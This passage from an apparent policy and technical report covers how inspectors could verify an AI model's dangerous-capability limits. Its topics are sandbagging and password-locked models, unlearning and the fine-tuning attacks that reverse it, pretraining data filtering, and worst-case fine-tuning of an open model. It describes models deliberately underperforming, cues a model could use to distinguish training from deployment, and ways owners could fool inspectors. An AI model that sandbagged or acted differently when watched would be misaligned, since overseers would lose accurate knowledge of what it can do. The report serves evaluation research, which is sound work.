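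This method also failed when the model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues suggest several clues a model might use, such as tasks with easily checked answers or text in the conversation that the model did not write. An inspector's final test therefore has to look like the earlier training, or a good score in training may not carry over.

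Methods that change a model's internal activity also need examples that are hard to get. Le and colleagues fitted their steering method using about 40 pairs of recordings, one of the model answering honestly and one of it holding back. For a password-locked model, they made the honest recordings with the password, which an inspector would not have. Niyigaba and colleagues instead wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it, which recovered part of the hidden ability without any demonstrations, and used the resulting responses in place of honest ones. This is more practical for an inspector, but it relies on the model revealing at least some of its ability when someone else starts the answer.

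### Recovering an ability and proving concealment

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. To recover an ability, an evaluator only has to make sure the model performs as well as it can. Proving that a model hid the ability also requires a way to clear honest models, which sometimes improved after training too.

Because Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, the evaluators kept their estimate of sandbagging on that task at 90%. But they trusted the method less after seeing the honest reference model also gain ten points on some of the reasoning puzzles.

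With hindsight, a threshold of 15 points gained would have separated the two groups. Leaving tic-tac-toe aside, the locked models gained at least 17 points on every task where they had been holding back by more than five points, and no honest model gained more than about ten. But the evaluators could not have known this in advance, and a different honest model might well have exceeded the threshold. Taylor and Bloom point out that there is no limit to how far an honest model's test score can fall short of its ability.

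They also argue that a password lock has the same basic structure as honest underperformance, because in both cases the model does better under some condition that the tester has not found. A tester who sees a jump in performance after training can tell that such a condition exists, but not whether anyone created it on purpose.

Asking the model does not settle this either. *Did you lie? (2026)* tested several models, including some the institute had released, with eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Two models that nobody had trained to hide anything gave false confessions. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so on three questions, including one about whether it was trained to underperform on certain tests, and the smaller Llama model did so on six.

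Detecting sandbagging still matters. The institute argues that a model found sandbagging may be deceptive in other ways, and an inspector who found that the owning state had deliberately concealed an ability would have reason to doubt its other declarations. But an inspector can often check a limit on ability without knowing why the first score was low. After one demonstration, Baobab answered 65% of the science questions correctly, so someone with its weights and one worked answer can achieve at least that score, whether or not the model had been holding back before.

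If the agreement limits only what a model can do with its present weights, the state that owns the model could argue that the inspector's demonstration taught it something new. The two sides could avoid some of that dispute by limiting the model's score after a stated amount of fine-tuning on agreed demonstrations. A state whose model exceeded the limit would then be in breach even if it had acted in good faith.

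## Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge

A state whose model exceeded an agreed limit might offer to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of withdrawing the model. In a process called unlearning, developers train the model further after ordinary training so that it loses what it knows about one subject, such as making pathogens more dangerous, and keeps the rest. If this removes the knowledge, the inspector can largely trust a low score on the subject. If it only makes the knowledge harder to reach, the model resembles a password-locked one, except that there is no password the inspector could use to check what it still knows.

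Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set stands for everything the developer wants to keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set but runs training backwards on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. It minimises

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and α sets how strongly the training protects other knowledge.

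Other methods work on the model's internal activity. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activity that dangerous text produces in a few layers and preserves the activity that other text produces. Representation rerouting is the circuit-breaking method that Hofstätter's team used to strengthen its locks. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to write about the subject as a model with no knowledge of it would. During unlearning, TAR (tamper attack resistance) repeatedly simulates an adversary who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and trains the model to withstand this.

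### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their forget set was 1,600 passages from hazardous biology papers, and their retain set was a similar amount of Wikipedia text. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training, which gave them 64 models, and added a TAR model released by TAR's inventors. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon, where guessing scores about 25%.

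The team attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts. Three searched automatically for strings of tokens that raised the score, one used a second language model to propose and revise additions to the prompt, and one added a handwritten preface that claimed the questions came from an answer key checked by experts. The other six attacks changed the model itself. Two altered its internal activity, one deleted 15% of its weights, two fine-tuned it on biology text, and one fine-tuned it on unrelated Wikipedia text.

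Each attack had to work on all the questions at once, because a string tailored to one question might push the model towards the right letter whether or not it knew the answer.

A model can also fail a biology test because the unlearning has damaged it so badly that it can't do anything well. To allow for this, the team gave each method a score:

unlearning score = (drop in biology score − drop in general ability) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

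General ability is an average in which a conversation test counts for half and two broad exams for a quarter each. With ELM, the model lost 46 points in biology and about 3 in general ability, so ELM scores (46 − 3)/45, or about 0.95. With TAR, it lost 42 points in biology but also 38 in general ability, so TAR scores only 0.09.

### How quickly fine-tuning reversed the unlearning

The table gives biology scores for the best version of several methods, with the conversation score as a check on fluency.

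| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or internal activity | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An inspector who could only use prompts would probably have cleared the representation rerouting model. The best of five prompt attacks raised its score by two points, to barely above chance, while the best attack on its internals raised it by 40 points. The score recovered from the model treated with ELM was slightly higher than the untreated model's.

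Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the leading methods within 16 training steps, using at most 128 passages. Their list of settings also includes some runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 passages, so a few of the highest scores may have come from those longer runs. Fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step on 64 passages raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

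TAR was the only method that resisted the attacks. The best attack on the TAR model's weights or internal activity raised its score by eight points. But the model could hardly hold a conversation, so the team was unimpressed by its resistance. A state could submit such a model for inspection but would have little use for it afterwards.

TAR's resistance also depended on the attacker's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, repeated the attack on a newer Llama model at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An inspector who tried only the lowest rate would have reported a ceiling about 30 points too low.

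### Estimating what an unknown prompt could do

No search is certain to find the best possible prompt, so Che and colleagues suggest using the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what that prompt would achieve. In their experiment, prompt attacks stood in for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Fine-tuning did worse than these attacks on only one of the 65 models, and worse than the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on five.

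Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each attack succeeded on each model. A model that resists some attacks therefore tends to resist similar ones, and the results of known attacks give some indication of how well it would resist unknown ones.

This pattern comes from one set of experiments, and the mathematics of training doesn't guarantee it. A short training run follows only one path through the possible weights, so a clever prompt may bring out an ability that the run misses. This happened with the untreated Llama model and two of the password-locked models that Niyigaba's team tested.

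The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the count of 65 models. All the models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. All had been through unlearning, so the fine-tuning had something to undo, but an inspector doesn't know in advance whether a model has been through unlearning or anything like it.

The estimate also doesn't carry over well from one test to another. Scores on WMDP-Bio and the institute's own test of biological ability were moderately correlated, at 0.64. After the team accounted for that correlation, the gains on WMDP-Bio from most attacks were of little use in predicting how a model would do on the institute's test. Fine-tuning a model and measuring it on a public exam therefore doesn't bound its performance in laboratory planning.

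The team then repeated the comparison on nine Llama models to see whether the result held for refusals. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with anything. Fine-tuning on 16 to 64 examples of compliance beat the best of the five prompt attacks on the eight refusing models, but not on the ninth, which had no refusals to remove.

But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works on the model over several turns of conversation. The two tended to succeed on the same models, so fine-tuning still gave some indication of which models were vulnerable, but it could understate how vulnerable they were. This matters for an agreement about network intrusion, where a model acts over many turns and there are many chances to steer it.

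An inspector could add a safety margin to the score after fine-tuning. A margin of four points would have been enough for the untreated Llama model, but these experiments can't show how large a margin the next model would need.

### Recovered or taught

Much of the text used in the fine-tuning attacks came from biology papers, and some of it from the same collection as the forget set. A model that scores higher after an attack may therefore have learned biology from that text, in which case the higher score does not show that the unlearning failed.

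Several results from Che and colleagues count against this. The best attack on the untreated model's internals raised its score by only one point, so the biology text taught that model almost nothing that the test measured. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that already knows a subject has less to learn from text about it. A better comparison would be a model that never learned the subject.

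The single-step run is stronger evidence. Its 64 passages came from biology papers that the benchmark's makers had classed as non-hazardous, and contained at most about 33,000 tokens. One small adjustment on that material seems unlikely to have taught six different models the answers to a test on hazardous biology.

The team also trained the models on Wikipedia text, which could teach them very little of what the exam covers. The gains from this training correlated with the gains from prompt attacks, including the institute's private one, as would be expected if both were bringing out knowledge that the unlearning had left behind. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar result from another team, which restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples.

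However, a model that learns answers very quickly did not necessarily hold them already, because it may only have been well prepared to learn them. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, built a model whose output carries no information about the right answers but which learns them in one training step. They kept a trained model's internal features and blanked out the layer that reads them, so the first step only has to reconnect the two.

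The other Rosati experiment, on learning rates, shows how ordinary learning can inflate a result. The untreated Llama model started at 48% on that team's version of the test and passed 60% after 10 to 30 steps at most learning rates. ELM started at 20% and needed 20 to 33 steps to pass 60% at the same rates. Both models ended well above the untreated model's starting score, so at least part of ELM's final score was probably new learning or practice with the test.

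Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, with Y the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it,

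I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so they estimate it with facts that can't be guessed from one another. They unlearn all the facts, split them at random into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second. The training can undo a general habit of withholding such facts, because the unlearning covered both groups. But it can't teach the second group, because the first contains no clues to it. The measure is

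recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on the second group after training) / (original model's score on the second group after the same training)

Dividing by the original model's score after the same training also removes the benefit of practising the question format.

Deeb and Roger used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and a version of the hazardous-knowledge test without overlapping questions. To make the model forget the facts, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate for knowledge from pre-training was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, so most of that knowledge had still been in the weights.

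Two checks support this reading. In the first, the researchers invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on most of the list. It scored at most 31% on the rest, not far above guessing, so the training had taught it very little about the others. In the second, they taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, so the first half must still have held the facts. The model's score fell from 98% to 35%, and training it on some of the birth years brought its score on the rest back to 83%.

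The method's recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods when the researchers had first added the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. They suspect that knowledge added to a model late is shallow and easy to remove. If so, testing unlearning on facts added this way will overstate how well it removes knowledge from pre-training.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. Their test also needs a long list of independent facts. Such a list exists for the properties of pathogens but not for a skill like programming, because training a model on half of what a programmer can do will teach it much of the other half. An inspector could therefore use the test to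 check a claim that a model has forgotten a body of knowledge, but would find it much harder to use for a skill like network intrusion.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Developers who publish a model's weights have a strong reason to want safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove, since anyone can train the published model. But an evaluator learns more when fine-tuning removes a safeguard quickly, because the model then shows what it can do. If the safeguard survives, the evaluator can't tell whether the ability is missing or well protected.

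So far, fine-tuning has undone the forgetting in most of these models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams have attacked such defences, the best have held for around several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the review.

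One reason for the gap is that developers tend to test their defences against a few fixed attacks. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned the attacks to each model instead. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including five with added defences, and tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it had already cut the general exam score from about 45% to 18%.

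These tests measure whether a model refuses, so they don't show that fine-tuning restores lost knowledge, but they illustrate why an inspector should monitor the model's general ability during training. Without the 90% rule, the settings that made one 8-billion-parameter model look most harmful also cut its general exam score from 59% to 18%. If a model damaged that badly then failed a test of intrusion skills, the inspector couldn't tell whether the original model had those skills.

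The length of training matters too. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models, continuing the same attack for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at the start. On one of the Llama models, at the highest learning rate, the defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the harmfulness scale, against 0.528 for the undefended one. One defence kept Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it also somewhat reduced the model's general ability, and the team can't say whether it would have held against a longer attack. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that resistance to one amount of training is no evidence of resistance to a larger amount. Likewise, if an inspector trains a model for a week and its score stays flat, that is no evidence that the score would stay flat if the owner trained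 it for a year.

A newer kind of safeguard interferes with training itself. Rosati and colleagues' paper on learning rates shows that a developer can rewrite a model's weights so that its answers stay practically the same but ordinary fine-tuning makes it collapse. In their language-model tests, strong enough versions of this safeguard defeated every learning rate tried and several more sophisticated training methods. They also prove that someone who understands the method can undo it, with effort that grows in proportion to the model's size. The state that owns the model would understand the method, but the inspector might not. If a model collapses under every training run, the inspector has reason to suspect such a safeguard but learns nothing about the ability it may be hiding.

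An owner that runs the training on the inspector's behalf has a simpler option, which is to reapply the unlearning afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method that, like its predecessors, does not resist full fine-tuning, but the developer can restore much of the unlearning by applying the same weight changes again. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but a state could also use it to return a model that appeared to have learned nothing from the inspector's demonstrations. To rule this out, the inspector would need to hold the weights or verify what happened to them after training.

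The strongest resistance to relearning in recent work comes from suppressing the knowledge during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. At one billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million when RMU was added afterwards, and 2.09 million with suppression throughout pre-training. The advantage of suppression grew with model size. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in that model's pre-training, and a state that still has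 the documents it filtered out could easily supply that much.

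## Models that never learned the dangerous knowledge

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead filter the relevant documents out of the training data. The locked models showed that a little training usually recovers an ability that researchers know is there. Inferring a model's abilities from fine-tuning also assumes that a little training does not produce missing knowledge, and researchers can test that assumption on filtered models because they know what they left out.

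### What the filter removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the team first removed biology-related documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The strict filter used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. It discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a second model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put back about half of them. Every filter the team tried added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

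The researchers used the same biology exam as Che and colleagues, WMDP-Bio, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version that does not show the model the options side by side. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a reply to the question.

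| Model | Multiple choice | Options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the second. On the multiple-choice test they scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because some knowledge got past the filter or because the questions still contained clues. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the lower scores. When the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 unrelated multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

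However, filtering lowered the models' scores by only 8 or 9 points on one test and 10 to 12 on the other, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The unfiltered model was not very good at the subject to begin with, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scores 65% on the same multiple-choice questions.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. For comparison, they ran the same attack on unfiltered models with circuit-breaking, the safeguard that had best resisted tampering in earlier tests.

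O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning throughout the 10,000 steps. They estimate that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training can withstand. None of the ten earlier studies they compared ran an attack of more than 3,000 steps, and Che and colleagues needed only 16 steps to undo the leading unlearning methods.

A model can be said to have "resisted" the attack even if its scores changed. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the models were resistant for up to 10,000 steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance. On either reading, filtering slowed the attack much more than circuit-breaking did.

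The models differed most clearly when the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, which contains little of what the exam tests. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, so the circuit-broken models had still contained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. An evaluator would expect this if almost any training can uncover hidden knowledge but only training on the subject can supply missing knowledge.

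When the researchers attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activity, multiple-choice scores rose more than expected, but scores on the second test did not. They suspect the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Training filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology also often raised the models' exam scores, though such documents could hardly have taught the right answers. An inspector who sees a score rise should therefore repeat the test in a different format before concluding that the model knows the subject.

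### The price of restoring the knowledge

The attack was long for this kind of research, but its 305 million tokens were only about 0.055% of the 550 billion that each model was originally trained on. Training one of the models took about 15,600 hours of time on high-end chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run took about ten hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $50.

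Such results are useful as estimates of what it costs to restore an ability. If fine-tuning restores it for $50, anyone with the weights, suitable data and $50 can do the same. If a $50 run fails, restoring the ability probably costs more than $50, but it may still be possible. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own result. An attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the code, chips and expertise to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

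A failed run does not firmly establish even the minimum effort needed to teach the model the dangerous knowledge, since a better method might have succeeded with less. A successful run is more informative, because it proves that the task takes no more effort than the evaluator used.

Computing may also be the cheapest part of the fine-tuning. WMDP's collections of papers and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. Data for a real weapon could be even harder to get. This is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker, but not for a state that owns the model and has kept the documents its filter removed.

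The number of training tokens needed to restore an ability also depends on what counts as restoring it. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical model was restored with 0.10 million tokens, about one three-thousandth of the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used. The experiments differed in subject, filter and model size. They also measured different things, and predicting medical text in general is probably easier to relearn than the specific facts an exam tests. An evaluator who reports the number of tokens therefore has to say which test the model had to pass.

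### Whether larger models cost more to restore

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones an agreement would cover, so it matters how the effect of filtering changes with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical text removed, again as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered out whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual tokens instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones.

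These figures describe training from scratch, not fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

A state's assurance that it filtered dangerous material out of its training data may be weak evidence that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Documents on other subjects often contain a few relevant sentences, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

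Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured the price of fine-tuning. They worked with protein language models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as other language models predict words. They trained models of five sizes on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives their results in dollars, based on their assumptions about chip prices and efficiency.

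| Parameters | Cost to restore prediction of viral proteins | Cost to restore prediction of mutations' effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they needed more training to recover because filtering had reduced their performance more. For predicting viral proteins, the training needed to recover also grew with model size as a share of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues note that this contradicts what Rathi and Radford found in language models.

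It is hard to say what this implies for the largest models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a protein model a thousand times larger than the largest one tested here would cost up to about $80,000. If it rose with the square of size, the cost would be closer to $80 million. The measurements fit a rate between the two, but they come from one family of models, with a single training run at each size. Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed knowledge during pre-training, also found that the computing needed to undo the suppression by fine-tuning grew more than fivefold from their smallest model to their largest.

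Filtering is already used as a safeguard in biology. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that fine-tuning made the model better at predicting excluded sequences, even ones that were not in the fine-tuning data. On a harder test closer to misuse, the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that fine-tuning can restore the filtered abilities to some degree.

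*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes a second test, in which 50 steps of fine-tuning, taking less than an hour on one chip, brought out the excluded ability that the researchers were looking for. The post adds that in some cases filtering had never really removed the knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the first of these tests can't show how much of the lost ability came back. It does show that a developer's decision to leave out the data is weak evidence about what the model can do after a little more training.

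### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use dangerous knowledge that someone else provides. They prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

Circuit-breaking had the opposite strengths. It was easily undone by fine-tuning, but it made models much worse at using biology passages in the prompt. Models with both safeguards resisted either attack on its own. But no model, whatever its safeguards, resisted fine-tuning when it was also given the abstract.

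An inspector who tests a filtered model without documents or a search tool mainly measures what the model remembers. The result can support an upper bound on what the model does from memory, but the state that owns the model will not limit it to memory. Suppose a model scores 25% on its own and 80% with the right papers in the prompt. A state laboratory has the papers, so the relevant figure for an agreement is 80%.

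Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the filtered model still lacks the ability, because an abstract containing the answer is much like the dictionary in their translation example. An inspector could accept this and still record a violation, because the agreement is about what the state can do with the model.

O'Brien and colleagues offer one reason to worry less, which is that an attacker who can find the right document with a search tool can also read it without the model's help. This argument is good for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is weaker for a model that can combine hundreds of papers into a working plan. To get an upper bound that covers such use, the inspector would have to test the model with the documents and tools its owner would give it.

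### Telling recovery from teaching

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the evaluator may need to know whether the training recovered an ability or taught it. Training on unrelated text is a useful check because it undid circuit-breaking but did not raise the scores of models trained on filtered data. It could still miss an ability that has been suppressed more robustly.

Another check is to give an unfiltered comparison model the same training. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, which their filter had allowed. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model that had received no fine-tuning. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher, so much of the filtered model's apparent recovery was practice at the task. An inspector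 will rarely have an unfiltered version of the model to compare with, and must usually judge from the training run itself.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike, proposes doing this by measuring, in bits, how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. The loss on an example depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 2 bits at a probability of 25% and 0.2 bits at 87%.

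In a thought experiment, a sender has questions and answers, and a receiver has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the model. The sender transmits the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. Both then train their copies on it, and the sender transmits the next. Answers to which the model already gives high probability take few bits to send. The total number of bits measures how poorly the model predicted the answers as it learned.

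Some of that surprise would remain however well the model had learned the task, so the authors subtract the finished model's loss on new examples. The result is the excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and answer, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on them, and ℓ is its loss on that answer. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If training repeats the examples, the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

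Suppose an inspector trains two models on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for five questions and then drops to 0.2, so its excess description length is 5 × (2 − 0.2), or 9 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over all 100 questions. It averages 0.9 bits above its final level, so its excess description length is about 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took in ten times as much information, so the first looks more like a model that already had the ability.

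### What the measure can establish

The paper's theorems are more modest than this interpretation, and they do not prove that a small total means the ability was already there. They show that the excess description length is never negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Divided by the number of examples, it equals the finished model's advantage over the average of the models along the way. If training reaches the best possible loss, then as the amount of data grows without limit, the per-example value approaches an older measure that compares the model with that loss.

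The paper offers simplified models of learning as illustrations. One explains why recovery might take so little information. Suppose an AI model is undecided between four ways of treating a task, and each would give a different answer to some question. The correct answer to that question carries only 2 bits, but it identifies the right way to treat the task, and the model can then do the whole task.

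In another illustration, a model is taught a task made up of many separate concepts, and each example teaches one of them, chosen at random. Early on, the model gains little from each example because it still fails on most of the concepts in the test. The gain per example rises as the training set grows, and falls only once most further examples repeat what the model already knows. With 100 concepts, the gain per example peaks at about 179 examples. If the training is recovering knowledge rather than teaching it, the gain per example should fall from the start. An inspector would have to repeat the training with sets of different sizes to see which pattern applies.

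Companion experiments tested these predictions on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Both patterns appeared as expected, and the measure fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn. The researchers also taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the main task. The information needed for the main task then fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to recovery. This is better evidence than the illustrations because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand.

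*Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, found that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted weights instead of bits, and found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap.

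The measure is weak for an inspection partly because it depends on how the evaluator trains the model. If the learning rate in the earlier example had been too low, so that the first model's loss stayed at 2 bits for 50 examples before dropping, the total would have been 90 bits instead of 9, and a recovered ability would have looked like a taught one. A lock that slows down fine-tuning could have the same effect, and the owning state could install one on purpose.

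It is also least reliable when examples are scarce. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number, so it is about five times as large with four examples as with 100. Many of the most striking recoveries in earlier experiments used hundreds of passes over one demonstration, and training that long on so little data may break the assumption behind the theorem. Learning the format of an answer can also distort the total, so the authors advise counting only the tokens that contain the answer. They have worked out the theory only for supervised fine-tuning, not yet for reinforcement learning.

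The multiplication experiment suggests that there is no sharp line between a hidden ability and an absent one. A state could teach its model every component of network intrusion except the last. The model would fail the inspector's test because it lacked the ability, but a few more bits of training would be enough for it to pass. If the inspector wants to know what the state could do within a month, the number of bits still missing is more useful than knowing whether the model already has the ability.

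## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its own open model

The most direct way to estimate what an owner could train a model to do is for the owner to try. OpenAI did this in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 117 billion parameters. After that, anyone could fine-tune the model, and OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, and what it could do afterwards.

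Earlier assessments of open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An evaluator can learn little from this about a model that an attacker has retrained. OpenAI compared its retrained model with the High danger level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the team left this out because the model was far from High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

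### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train the model a good deal further, but lacked the expertise and computing power to build a similar one from scratch.

The second assumption depends more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes the experiments, staff and data that made the run succeed, which the attacker would struggle to buy.

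OpenAI used the tools of a model's owner, but it was estimating the most that a well-funded outsider could get from the model. The bound for a developer like OpenAI itself could be higher. A state with its own advanced AI industry could extend the pre-training, or use what it learned from one model to build a better one. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the outsider OpenAI had in mind. A biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and published the result would have been outside the scope.

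### How OpenAI trained the model

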